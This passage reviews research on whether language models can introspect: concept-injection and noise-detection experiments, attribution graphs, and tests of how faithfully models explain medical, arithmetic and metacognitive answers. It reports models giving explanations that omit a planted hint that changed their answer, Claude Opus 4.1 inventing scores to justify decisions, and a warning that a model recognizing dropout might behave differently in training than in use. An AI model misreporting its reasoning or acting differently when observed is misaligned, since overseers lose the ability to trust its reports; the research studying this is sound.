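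Much of the variation followed the model's starting preference. The more firmly a model favoured NO before the injection, the further the injection moved it towards YES. Sridharan suspects that injection weakens any firm preference rather than favouring YES specifically. If so, it should also move answers about obvious truths towards NO. To test this, Sridharan asked questions such as "Is the Earth round?" and "Was this a control trial (no injection)?" Several models, including the largest Qwen, did move towards NO on the obvious truths. Other results did not fit the explanation. A small Gemma model moved towards YES on both kinds of question, and a mid-sized Qwen became more likely to call an injected trial a control. Across individual questions, though, strong preferences in either direction tended to shrink. Weakening a preference for NO can raise the probability of YES to 50% at most,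 so it cannot explain higher values.

#### Questions that "yes" cannot answer

Hahami and colleagues also gave Llama tasks in which a push towards answering YES would not help. In one, they showed it ten sentences, injected a concept at one of them and asked which sentence had the injection. They used each set of sentences ten times, with the injection at a different sentence each time, so the model could not work out the answer from wording or position alone. With an injection at layer 2, the model chose the right sentence up to 88% of the time, against 10% for guessing. In another task, they injected a concept at two sentences with different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. The model was right up to 83% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and did better when the strengths were further apart.

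Both abilities depended on early injection. Localization fell to chance for injections from about layer 11 onwards, and strength comparison did so beyond layer 10. The researchers injected a concept at layer 2 and examined the attention heads, the parallel units of the attention mechanism. All 32 heads at layer 3 increased their attention to the affected sentence more than to any other. The researchers then applied the logit lens, which shows which words the model would favour if it stopped at a middle layer. In a version of the task with five sentences, layer 4 favoured the right number on 28% of trials and layer 20 on 72%. The model evidently needs many layers to turn the disturbance into an answer, and the disturbance fades along the way. Claude Opus 4.1 did best with injections about two-thirds of the way through its layers, so localization in Llama and detection in Claude may rely on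 different mechanisms.

These tasks rule out a uniform push towards YES, but an injection might still lead the model to choose the affected sentence whatever the question. Hahami and colleagues did not ask unrelated questions about the same sentences, which would have shown whether this happens.

### Asking about the wrong concept

If a model can identify an injected concept, its answer should depend on whether the question names that concept. In Sridharan's mismatch test, the model is told that the researcher may have injected a thought about "oceans" and is asked whether it detected one. Sridharan injected "oceans" on some trials and, on others, one of the five concepts whose vectors were least similar to it, such as "masquerades". The matching concept did not move the answer significantly further towards YES than the wrong one did in any of the 14 models.

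Sridharan concludes that correct reports in open models arise in two steps. First, the injection disrupts the model's tendency to answer NO, so the model sometimes reports a detection. Second, the vector is still active while the model writes the rest of its answer, which makes the injected word the likely continuation after "the injected thought is about". Sridharan calls this second effect concept leakage.

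In a comment on Sridharan's post, a researcher from another team objected that leaving the injection on during the answer adds noise and makes a correct name uninformative. The commenter's team injects a concept only during an earlier part of the conversation and stops before the model answers, so a correct name must draw on what the model stored at earlier positions. This is a good objection to any inference from naming. It is weaker against the mismatch test, where both the matching and the wrong vector were active, although noise could have hidden a small difference between them.

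The mismatch test has the more basic limit that it can provide evidence against access to the concept, but not against detection. A model that could detect an injection without knowing which concept was injected would also answer YES about equally often in both conditions.

### Detecting an injection without knowing its content

Lederman and Mahowald argue that large open models have such an alarm. They asked Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B Lindsey's question, using Lindsey's 50 concepts and 771 more. On sham trials, Qwen gave no false alarms in 30 attempts and Llama none in 50. At the layer where each model did best, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its answers and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model correctly identified the concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. These rates exclude garbled and off-topic answers, which strong injections often produced.

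#### Asking about another model

To test whether the "yes" answers were about the model's own state, Lederman and Mahowald gave the model a transcript in which a researcher asks another AI about injected thoughts. They injected a concept into the model as it read the transcript and asked whether anyone had injected a thought into the other AI. The model had no evidence of that, so it should have answered no. At many injection layers, it answered yes as often as when asked about itself.

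Lederman and Mahowald then focused on layers where the first-person rate was clearly higher. Even at one of these layers, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of coherent answers when the researchers said they might give it that sensation, and it said yes in 16.3% when they asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported injected thoughts of its own at a rate of between 30% and 60% at such layers. A push towards accepting odd claims thus accounts for a good part of the detections, but not all.

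The comparison with another AI is weaker evidence than Lederman and Mahowald first thought. An earlier version of their study treated the first-person advantage as evidence of direct access, meaning that the model did not infer its answer. But the prompt about the other AI, which included a transcript, was also much longer than the first-person prompt. When they asked Qwen about itself in a prompt of that length, its detection rate at early layers fell by about as much. When they asked about another AI in a short prompt, the rate was well above that for the long version, though often still below the first-person rate. They withdrew the earlier interpretation. The advantage that remains with short prompts still favours direct access, but it depends on delicate wording and an unfamiliar conversation format.

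#### Wrong guesses and late answers

Stronger evidence comes from the models' mistakes. Qwen named a specific wrong concept on 4,733 trials, and 3,542 of those guesses (74.8%) were "apple". Llama's most frequent wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3%. When asked to name a word without any injection, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97%, so it may be falling back on a default. A default doesn't explain Llama's guesses, because Llama gives "apple" a probability of only 0.01% for the same request. In both models, the wrong guesses were more concrete, positive and common words than the injected concepts. If detection involved partial knowledge of the concept, the wrong guesses should often have been close to it in meaning.

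Three further experiments separated detection from identification. In one, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's "Ok" before the question with the concept's name, such as "Bread." This produced no false alarms on sham trials. On injected trials, it raised Qwen's detection rate by up to 11.4 percentage points and its identification rate by up to 17.7. The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a written clue would help the model name the concept under almost any theory.

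In the next experiment, they stopped injecting before Qwen began its answer. Detection barely changed. For injections at layer 50 and above, the model mentioned the right concept much less often, as expected if concept leakage occurs. For injections at layers 20 to 40, it mentioned the concept about as often as before. At those layers, the model can name the concept without an active vector, so some information about the concept must persist from the prompt. Lederman and Mahowald accept that such traces persist, and add that a trace can influence the answer without the detection mechanism using it.

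The timing of the guesses fits their account. Qwen's claim of detection often came with the first word of its answer. "Apple" and other wrong guesses appeared about 12 words in, while correct names appeared after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 for layer 35. Qwen seems to produce a claim of detection, then a default word, and the correct name only if the injection eventually outweighs that default.

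The same model can get different results under different scoring rules. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* (2026) applied Lindsey's strict criterion and found no successes in 400 trials, and further searches over layers and strengths also found none. Lederman and Mahowald reported identification rates of up to 12.9% on that model, but they told their grader to be very lenient, so it could accept "animal" for "deer". Lindsey's criterion also excludes trials in which the model detects an injection but doesn't identify the concept.

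Lederman and Mahowald do not think their findings explain introspection away. They compare the models to Nisbett and Wilson's participants, who confidently gave reasons that had little to do with what had influenced them. On this view, "I detect an injected thought" can be a true report with the right cause, even though "it is about apples" in the same sentence is a confabulation.

### An alarm that also responds to strange prompts

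In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that models can detect injections but question what the models are detecting. They set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first, privileged access, requires a report to depend on internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone. This is close to Song and colleagues' definition. The second, second-order computation, requires the report to come from a representation about the model's own representations, such as "my normal processing has changed". This resembles Lindsey's metacognitive condition.

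Privileged access is not enough, because even a simple threshold rule can have it. Suppose a program prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector exceeds a certain length. Many injections lengthen the vector, so the program would detect them reliably, which no reader of the prompt could do, even though it only checks a threshold. Singh and colleagues classify the self-prediction results of Binder and colleagues in a similar way. A model can predict the second character of its answer by working out internally what it would write and reading off that character. An outsider can't easily do that, but the model need not represent anything about its own processing to do it.

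Lindsey's experiment meets the condition of privileged access by design, because injected and sham trials use the same text. But the model's activations were both altered and unusual on every injected trial, and neither on any sham trial, so a model that responded to anything unusual would give the same answers as one that responded to alteration. Singh and colleagues therefore added "gaslight" trials, on which they changed only the prompt. They preceded the usual explanation of the experiment with a statement that the model was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

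When the only options were an injected thought or none, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced the pattern seen in Claude, with very few false alarms and a fair number of detections. Both also reported injected thoughts on gaslight trials. With a third option for manipulation through the text, Llama 70B scored near chance and chose "injected thought" too often, while Qwen3-32B strongly favoured "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options and also failed with three. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported anything.

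The two-option result is easy to discount, because a model that has just read that it is obsessed with sushi might reasonably call this an injected thought, especially if the only alternative is "nothing". The three-option test is fairer, and it clearly shows that the tested models' reports do not track changes to activations in particular. The models could still have a second-order representation. Singh and colleagues argue that a representation of "my processing is abnormal" ought to respond to many kinds of abnormality, and a strange prompt could be one. They also say that a model could pass their test without meeting the second condition, because it might have learned the signature of each manipulation.

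They propose looking inside the model for better evidence. A candidate representation should respond to suitably varied abnormalities, and later layers should use it for a purpose such as hedging an answer. Researchers should also be able to separate it from the cue that activates it. If it responds to long vectors, for example, they could lengthen vectors without injecting a concept, and inject concepts without lengthening the vectors.

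#### Labels that a classifier can predict from the words

Singh and colleagues applied their first condition to another type of experiment, in which a model predicts labels that researchers derive from its activations. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) ran Llama on short descriptions of actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". They picked a direction in its activations and gave each sentence one of two labels based on its position along that direction. They then gave Llama some of the labeled sentences and asked it to label new ones. It scored well above chance, which they took as a sign that it could monitor its activations.

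The labels might follow the meaning of the sentences. In one version, the direction came from a classifier that separated ethical violations from acceptable acts, so a model could succeed by judging the ethics. Singh and colleagues tested this by shuffling the ethical labels before training the classifier, which produced an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to ethics. The model's accuracy fell close to what it would have scored by always choosing the more common label.

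In another version, the direction was the one along which the activations varied most. Singh and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's vectors, and gave it only the word vectors that enter the first layer. The probe predicted the labels at least as well as the model did.

They found the same with an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), in which models read a false claim, such as that the capital of France is Rome. The models then predicted how strongly their own activations favoured the fact and the claim, choosing one of three labels for each. Gemma 3 27B predicted the labels for the fact with 48% accuracy and those for the claim with 42%. A probe that saw only the unprocessed vectors for "France" and "Rome" reached 57% and 50%. For Llama 3 70B, the model scored 46% and 54%, and the probe 50% and 55%.

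These controls show that high accuracy in such experiments does not require access to internal states. They can't rule out that the models used such access, since different methods can reach the same accuracy. The shuffled labels are more informative on this point, but they also made the task harder. An arbitrary direction among thousands may be hard to learn from a few examples, even for a model with access to it.

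### Disturbances with no meaning

Many of these difficulties arise because concept vectors make a model more likely to mention the concept. To avoid this problem, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, used dropout and Gaussian noise, which don't represent any concept. Dropout sets each number in a vector to zero with probability p and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p) to keep the average the same. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each number. The researchers applied one or the other at the tokens of a single sentence, in every layer, in eight open models with 8 to 36 billion weights.

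When a prompt contained two sentences and one was disturbed, all eight models could identify the disturbed one. With a strong enough disturbance, they were right about 80% of the time or more, and most reached 100%. The researchers then asked questions of a kind that Hahami and colleagues had not, such as which of the two sentences was about animals. If the disturbance merely made the model more likely to choose the disturbed sentence, accuracy on these questions would have dropped to 50%, because that sentence was the right answer only half the time. Every model had a range of strengths at which it detected the disturbance and still answered more than 95% of these questions correctly. For most models, the researchers also ruled out the possibility that the model chose the disturbed sentence merely because it seemed less probable as text.

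Fornasiere and colleagues next showed the models a single sentence and asked whether anyone had disturbed it. Without a disturbance, no model said yes more than 12.6% of the time. With the strongest disturbances, most said yes at least 66% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for noise. No model said yes more than 17.1% of the time to unrelated questions whose answer was no. So neither a general push towards "yes" nor a weakening of preferences explains the result in these models. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 31B and Olmo 3.1 32B did worse than the other five.

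The hardest task was to identify whether the disturbance was dropout or noise. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B became more accurate for both as the disturbance grew stronger. Qwen3-32B was strongly biased toward answering "dropout". At the lowest strengths, it gave that answer on 95.8% of dropout trials and 95.6% of noise trials, a d′ of almost zero. At the highest, it did so on 99% of dropout trials and 85.5% of noise trials, a d′ of about 1.3. Its answers then partly distinguished the two disturbances, although it still got most noise trials wrong. With the labels "masking" and "jitter", the bias disappeared, and the model correctly identified noise up to 86.7% of the time. None of 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "X" and "Y" or "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced a similar pattern.

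Most of the other models could learn the distinction from a few labelled examples in the prompt. The two Qwen models learned less well when the researchers swapped the labels, so that examples of dropout were labelled "noise". This again suggests that they already connected the words with the right disturbances. Neither model was trained with dropout or noise, according to their technical documentation. Fornasiere and colleagues cannot fully explain how a model could link a word it knows from text to a change in its own activations. They warn that a model that can recognize dropout might use it to tell training from ordinary use and behave differently in each.

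The study complicates the idea that models detect only the presence of a disturbance, because two models could also extract at least one other fact about it. It largely does not address the objection of Singh and colleagues, because the researchers did not compare disturbed activations with manipulative prompts. Qwen3-32B, which was tested in both studies, could distinguish two kinds of random disturbance but could not distinguish an injected concept from a strange instruction.

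### Trained denials and the burden of proof

*LLM Introspection* (Derek Shiller, December 2026) is the broadest attempt so far to sort out these findings. Shiller repeated existing injection experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much of the results could be explained without introspection. He calls the results "fairly messy". Other explanations can account for much of what looks like introspection, and Shiller thinks they generally undermine the case for it, although a definite conclusion is not yet possible.

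One complication Shiller examined is the model's trained identity. Developers often train assistants to describe themselves as AI systems without thoughts or feelings. Such a model may deny an "injected thought" because the phrase implies that it has thoughts. These denials would hide real detections, but they could also make weak evidence look strong. A model that always denies having thoughts gives no false alarms on sham trials. If an injection disrupts the denial, "yes" answers will appear only on injected trials, just as they would if the model had detected something.

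Olmo 3.1 32B allows a partial test because its developers have released versions from each stage of training. It located disturbances accurately but rarely reported one when it saw a single sentence. Fornasiere and colleagues suspected that post-training had taught it to deny disturbances. They found that direct preference optimization, a stage that trains a model to favour the better of two answers, had made Olmo more likely to answer no to any question without a clear answer, including whether a coin had landed on heads. Its sensitivity to disturbances had not fallen. Olmo's denials therefore reflect a general tendency to answer no to uncertain questions, rather than a specific tendency to avoid describing itself. This result may not hold for other models, or for questions about a "thought", which is a more loaded word than "disturbance".

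Shiller concludes that the burden of proof now lies with researchers who have special access to the leading closed models, who should show that these models differ from open ones if they believe so. The argument assumes that current training should not be expected to produce introspection by default. Open models behave much as Claude did, and much of that behaviour can be explained without introspection. This is a reasonable basis for deciding who should run the next experiment, but it is weaker evidence about Claude, because two models can give similar answers for different reasons. The starting assumption is also open to dispute, since the noise results show some sensitivity to internal disturbances in models that were not trained to have it.

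### Which explanations remain for which models

No single explanation fits every model, and the same explanation can fail on one task and succeed on another.

| Explanation | Evidence against it | Where it remains possible or likely |
|---|---|---|
| A push towards "yes" on any question | Five of the eight models that Fornasiere and colleagues tested with noise and dropout; Qwen3-235B at some layers | Accounts for all yes/no detection in Llama 3.1 8B; possible in many of Sridharan's 14 models; a moderate push remains possible in Claude |
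| A disturbance attracts the model to the affected sentence | All eight models tested with noise and dropout | Concept localization in Llama 3.1 8B |
| An alarm without content | Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B, for noise and dropout only | Likely in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B; possible in Claude |
| An alarm that also responds to strange prompts | None so far | Likely in Llama 3.1 70B; possible in Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B and Claude |

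These results may not carry over to the largest closed models. Hahami and colleagues allow that the ability could depend on scale, since the evidence that a general push explains everything comes from a model with only 8 billion weights. But scale is probably not the only factor. Sridharan's models showed no steady improvement with size, and Lindsey found large differences between Claude variants that shared a base model and differed only in post-training. Laboratories keep the details of post-training private, so outsiders cannot choose an open model whose post-training matches Claude's.

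Results also depend on experimental details. Llama 3.1 405B had no successes in one study and some in another, and Qwen3-235B's answers changed with the length of the prompt. Lindsey's grading was stricter than Lederman and Mahowald's, yet Opus 4.1 named the concept on about 20% of trials, more often than either model they tested. Opus 4.1 may have better access to the concept, but Lindsey, too, left the injection on while the model wrote, so the injected vectors may instead leak into Claude's answers more readily.

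Anthropic could distinguish these possibilities with existing experiments. It could ask Claude about a concept other than the injected one (a mismatch test), stop the injection before the answer begins, and add trials with a manipulative prompt. Commenters on *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* agreed that the mismatch test on Claude would be decisive and that only someone at Anthropic could run it.

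## Reports about ordinary work: biology, medical and arithmetic tasks

Even a decisive result on injected concepts would not show whether models can describe their ordinary work. A model might detect that someone had altered its activations and still be unable to explain how it reached a diagnosis. An injected concept is also easy to report because a single word names it, while a computation is a series of steps spread over many layers. Later layers use the result of each step, but the model doesn't need to represent the whole procedure anywhere.

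Reports about ordinary tasks are also harder for researchers to check. Because the researchers did not plant the internal state themselves, they first have to find out what the model did, and a mistake there can lead them to misjudge whether the report is true.

### A diagnosis and a sum

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, handled individual prompts. "Biology" is a metaphor here. The researchers compare a trained model to a living organism, whose intricate mechanisms arose from a simple process, and their tools to a microscope. Most of the prompts are not about living things.

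Their main tool is the attribution graph. Single neurons in a model usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for part of the model, built from 30 million "features" that often represent something recognizable, such as a symptom. For a given prompt, the graph shows which features were active and how strongly each influenced the others, from the input words to the output. The researchers remove the weak links and manually group similar features. Because the graph describes the substitute rather than the real model, they treat it as a hypothesis and test it by suppressing a group of features in the real model and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

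The method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even in those cases, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model did.

#### The unstated diagnosis

One prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to name the one other symptom most worth asking about. Its two most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, but features that normally respond to that word were active. Pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by blood pressure. A weaker set of features represented an alternative diagnosis, a disorder of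 the gallbladder or bile ducts.

When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of the rival diagnosis. Because the text was the same, the unstated diagnosis must have shaped the original answer.

After its original answer, the model explained that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia. This report matched its internal state, but anyone with medical training would have given the same reason after reading the prompt. The suppression test measured only which question the model chose, so it doesn't show whether the internal state also caused the explanation.

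In another case, the explanation matched the graph less closely. The model proposed asking a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles about chest pain. Its explanation listed his symptoms, said that they suggested heart failure, and added that chest pain would point to something more acute. In the graph, the heart-failure features received input from the breathlessness and the swelling, but features for acute coronary syndrome, which also favoured "chest", received only weak input from any symptom in the prompt. The written explanation reads like a single line of reasoning, but Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model runs many rules of thumb in parallel, some more clinically sound than others.

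#### Carrying the one

To add 36 and 59, the model used two sets of features side by side. One estimated the size of the sum, going from "something near 36 plus something near 60" to "the sum is near 92". The other worked out the last digit from what amounts to a memorized table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got this answer, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

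This account is partly right: the model did combine the 6 and the 9, but it made a rough estimate of the total instead of carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The last-digit features were also active in other contexts. In a list of scientific references, they helped the model predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

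Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how models learn. A model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it develops its own internal method for adding during training, so its explanation may not describe the method it uses.

This case is hard to classify as either a failure of access or a failure of report. Later layers had access to the result of each step, because they combined the results into 95. But the model may not have represented anywhere that it was using two routes, and if so, it had no such information to report when asked. One false explanation isn't enough to show whether that representation existed.

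Both cases concern single prompts and a model that Anthropic released in October 2024, so they cannot show how current models make diagnoses or add numbers. Tools for reading intermediate results have since improved, as in Gurnee and colleagues' 2026 experiment with silent arithmetic in Sonnet 4.5. Meanwhile, much of the research on explanations has turned to tests that don't require access to the model's internals, and so can cover many questions and closed models.

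### Medical exam questions

Few studies on life-science problems compare the reasons a model gives for an answer with the reasons that produced it. An explanation is faithful if the two match. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of how researchers grade medical answers, calls faithfulness "the clearest gap", although it notes at least one direct clinical test. Graders cannot judge faithfulness just by reading an explanation, because it can be complete and medically correct even if the reasons it gives did not produce the answer.

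At least three studies have tested faithfulness on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. All three remove a piece of information from a question and check whether the model's answer changes.

The most careful of these is by Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, who used 30 MedQA questions about hypothetical patients. For each question, GPT-4o listed the concepts in the case, such as the patient's vital signs, and rewrote the question without each one in turn. The researchers collected 50 answers to every version. If P(y) is the probability that the model chooses answer y to the original question, and P′(y) is the probability once a concept is gone, the effect of the concept is

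effect = Σ P′(y) log [P′(y) / P(y)],

summed over the possible answers. It is zero if removing the concept changes nothing. The researchers also measured how often the model's explanations cited each concept as a reason. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between the two measures, so a model scores 1 if it cites concepts in proportion to their effects.

GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. With so few questions, the uncertainty is too large to rank the models, but all three scored well below 1. One question concerned a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice and refused treatment and meals. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answer more than any other concept (0.32), but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. It always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

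Newer models did no better on a cruder test. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 MedQA questions to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models explained their answers in up to five steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out the text quoted in one step at a time and asked the question again. This changed the answer for only about 10% of the steps.

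Afolabi and colleagues add that removing steps helped the models more often than it harmed them, which they take as a further sign of unfaithfulness. The figures don't support this well. For GPT-5, the rate of harm is calculated from the 92 questions it had answered correctly, and the rate of help from the 8 it had answered wrongly, on which it was probably unsure anyway. Overall, blacking out text made all three models slightly less accurate.

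Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six models and 150 questions. After each answer, they deleted the clinical concepts that the model had cited, one at a time. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. The share was lowest for symptoms (19.2%) and highest for anatomy (31.8%). It was lower when the model had answered correctly (21.2%) than when it had not (39.8%). Bolla and colleagues call this difference a paradox and suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

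A simpler explanation is that an easy case usually contains several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model can lose any one of them and still answer correctly. In the preeclampsia case, deleting the headache would probably have changed nothing, because the diagnosis depended mostly on pregnancy and blood pressure. A deletion test would then count the headache as a false reason even though it contributed. On a hard question, the model is closer to switching answers, so almost any deletion may change the result. This explanation fits Bolla and colleagues' own data, in which cited concepts mattered more on hard questions and less when a model gave the same answer every time.

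In one worked example, it is also unclear what the researchers deleted. The concepts counted as necessary include DiGeorge syndrome, which was the model's own diagnosis and does not appear in the case as printed. Low scores on deletion tests are therefore weak evidence that a cited reason played no part. Matton and colleagues' finding that a model never mentions its most influential clue is harder to dismiss.

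#### Planted hints

Afolabi and colleagues also added a line to each question stating that a particular option was correct. When this hint was wrong, GPT-5 followed it 74% of the time, Opus 4.1 80% and Gemini 85%. Opus 4.1 mentioned the hint in 51% of its explanations, and the other two almost never did. As in concept injection, the researchers know the cause because they planted it, but here they planted it in the text. The hint changed most of the answers, so redundant clues cannot explain why the models often failed to mention it.

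A model may leave a hint out of its explanation without inventing the reasoning it gives. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) gives an example in which a model considers whether a coin could travel across a sea of mercury. At first, the model wrote that mercury's high viscosity would stop the coin, and answered no. With a professor's opinion in the prompt, it wrote that mercury's viscosity was very low, and answered yes. The written steps may have led to each answer, even though they never mentioned that the professor's opinion had changed the premise. The omission would matter to a doctor, but it is a different failure from giving reasons that had no influence on the answer.

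Larger studies of hints mix academic subjects. *Lie to Me* (2026), for example, uses 300 questions from 57 subjects, plus 198 graduate-level science questions. An average over such a set cannot be treated as a result for biology.

The wording of the question also affects what models report. *The Self-Report Inversion* (2026) gave two Claude models 30 estimation problems, only some of them biological, with a misleading figure in each prompt. When asked what could bias the estimate, the models named the figure almost every time, whether or not it had affected them. When asked what had changed the estimate, they named it in 5–9% of answers. They named it in 42% of the 24 trials where the estimate had moved clearly towards the figure, and in 4.5% of the rest.

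This suggests the models had some information about the figure's real influence, but they may not have found it by introspection. In most cases where the figure in the prompt reliably had an effect, the model's typical answer was exactly that figure, so when the estimate came first, any reader could have seen the match.

### Models built for genes and cells

The study closest to laboratory biology is *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?* (2026). It examines models that combine language with biological data and compares the data they use with the reasons they give. One of them, C2S-Scale, identifies a cell's type from a list of its genes ordered by activity. Removing the genes that best distinguished a cell changed the model's label for it, so the model was using those genes.

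The model's explanations only partly reflected this. They named too many ribosomal genes, which help build proteins in almost every cell and so reveal little about a cell's type. These genes are very active, so they tend to come early in the list. Shuffling the list reduced their share of the explanation by 6.6 percentage points, but the model still named them too often. Removing the distinguishing genes changed the explanation's choice of genes more than removing equally active but uninformative ones did. The first genes in an explanation were relevant to the cell type, but the later ones were less so.

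Two related models had other problems. BioReason reasons from a DNA mutation to a disease, starting by naming the mutation, but one version responded only partly to the DNA sequence it was supposed to describe. BioReason-Pro predicts functions using the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes and proteins do. Its written reasoning mentioned functions that its final predictions left out.

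These results concern specialized models and compare explanations with inputs, not with internal states. They and the exam studies form a small literature, and no study in it has yet traced the circuits behind both a model's answer to a biology question and its account of that answer on a large set of problems.

### Acting on confidence without describing it

A model's choices, as well as its explanations, can show whether it can use information about itself. Researchers who study animals cannot ask for a report, so they let an animal skip trials on which it is unsure. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts this idea in the Delegate Game. A model sees a difficult question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, aiming to get as many right answers as possible for the team. The prompt includes 50 earlier questions that show how often the teammate was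 right. A model that can use its own uncertainty should hand over the questions it is likely to get wrong.

Ackerman tested each model beforehand to find out which questions it could answer. The main set, GPQA, has 447 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and another, SimpleQA, has obscure factual questions with short answers. A model could do well by passing on questions that merely look hard, so the analysis corrected for length, subject, human ratings of difficulty and similar cues. After this correction, many models still tended to keep the questions they could answer, but the correlation never exceeded 0.3, where 1 would mean perfect self-knowledge.

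A more sensitive measure used the model's own probabilities for the four options in the earlier test. Their entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

is zero when the model is certain of one option and highest when all four are equally likely. The correlation between entropy and the decision to delegate reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. Entropy tracks behaviour better than correctness does because a model can be confident and wrong.

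An earlier report on the experiments, *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, found that 8 of 11 models were significantly more accurate on the GPQA questions they chose to answer than on the full set, compared with only 2 models on SimpleQA. This looked like the reverse of the human pattern, since people seem to find it easier to judge whether they know a fact than whether they can solve a problem.

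Most of the contrast came from the format. GPQA offers four options, while SimpleQA requires the model to produce an answer. Ackerman made a short-answer version of GPQA and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA. Several models that had failed on the factual questions succeeded when given the options, and short answers made GPQA much harder for them to judge. Some models also delegated far too often or too rarely, which hid whatever signal they had. A measure less affected by how often a model delegated showed a significant signal in most models on all four sets, which suggests that failures on SimpleQA came mainly from poor use of the signal rather than its absence. The later paper found no significant difference between factual and reasoning questions.

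This may not be self-knowledge. In the standard game, the model's next token is either an answer or the letter for "delegate". If no answer has a high probability, the model may choose "delegate" by default, without assessing its confidence. Ackerman ran a version in which the model first had to choose only between answering and delegating. The effect shrank, but models that had done well in the main game generally still showed it.

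Ackerman also asked the models to rate their confidence on the same questions, which allows a direct comparison between self-report and behavior in the game. In most cases, the ratings followed superficial signs of difficulty more closely than the delegation choices did, and followed the models' own entropy less closely. Some information about uncertainty therefore affected the models' choices more than their stated confidence. Delegation was also an imperfect measure, since superficial cues often influenced it as much as the models' own uncertainty did.

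Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its choices without being asked. The prompt gave it no feedback on its earlier answers, but it invented scores that fit its decisions. It claimed a score of 11 out of 50 in one case where it delegated, and 32 out of 50 in another where it answered. Opus 4.1 also did poorly at the game, so there is no sign that a good signal guided its choices despite the false explanations.

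For most models, the practical benefit was small. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team score was higher than the better player would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. Ackerman used a question's subject only as a correction, so the study has no separate result for biology.

### A necessary step that models do not state

Attribution graphs give an incomplete view of how a model solved a task. Another approach is to design a task that a model can hardly solve without a particular step. Ryd did this in *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* with two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. In the clearest task, the prompt contains two tables. The first gives a number for each of several Greek letters, and the second gives a colour for each number. The model receives two letters and must answer with a colour.

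The rule is to look up both numbers, subtract the smaller from the larger, and find the colour for the difference. If alpha is 9 and beta is 4, the answer is the colour for 5. The instructions don't mention subtraction, so the model has to learn it from examples. Ryd generated new tables for every example to prevent memorization. He also trained the models to answer immediately, so they had to do the subtraction inside their layers.

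The models learned the task but generally could not state a correct reason for their answers and made up wrong ones instead. The same happened with chess puzzles and with an invented board game in which a piece could capture only from certain squares. The models did describe one rule fairly well, sorting numbers in increasing order, but that is also the first rule anyone would guess.

In a variant of the table task where the hidden step was addition, the trained model often stated the rule correctly, but Ryd found that the untrained model guessed addition about as often. The correct answers were therefore not evidence of self-knowledge. When trained on the board game with written reasoning, both models learned to play, but neither stated the right rules, and gpt-oss-20b kept writing that it did not know them.

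The failure has several possible causes. Ryd's training was narrow, and long training on chess damaged the models' ability to explain anything about chess. Some of the questions also did not test access to a current state. When Ryd asked for the rules in a new conversation, the model had not just solved an example, so it could answer only from what training had stored. Follow-up questions asked directly after an answer are a fairer test. Ryd also inferred the subtraction from the task's design without looking for it in the activations, although it is hard to see how a model could handle new tables without it.

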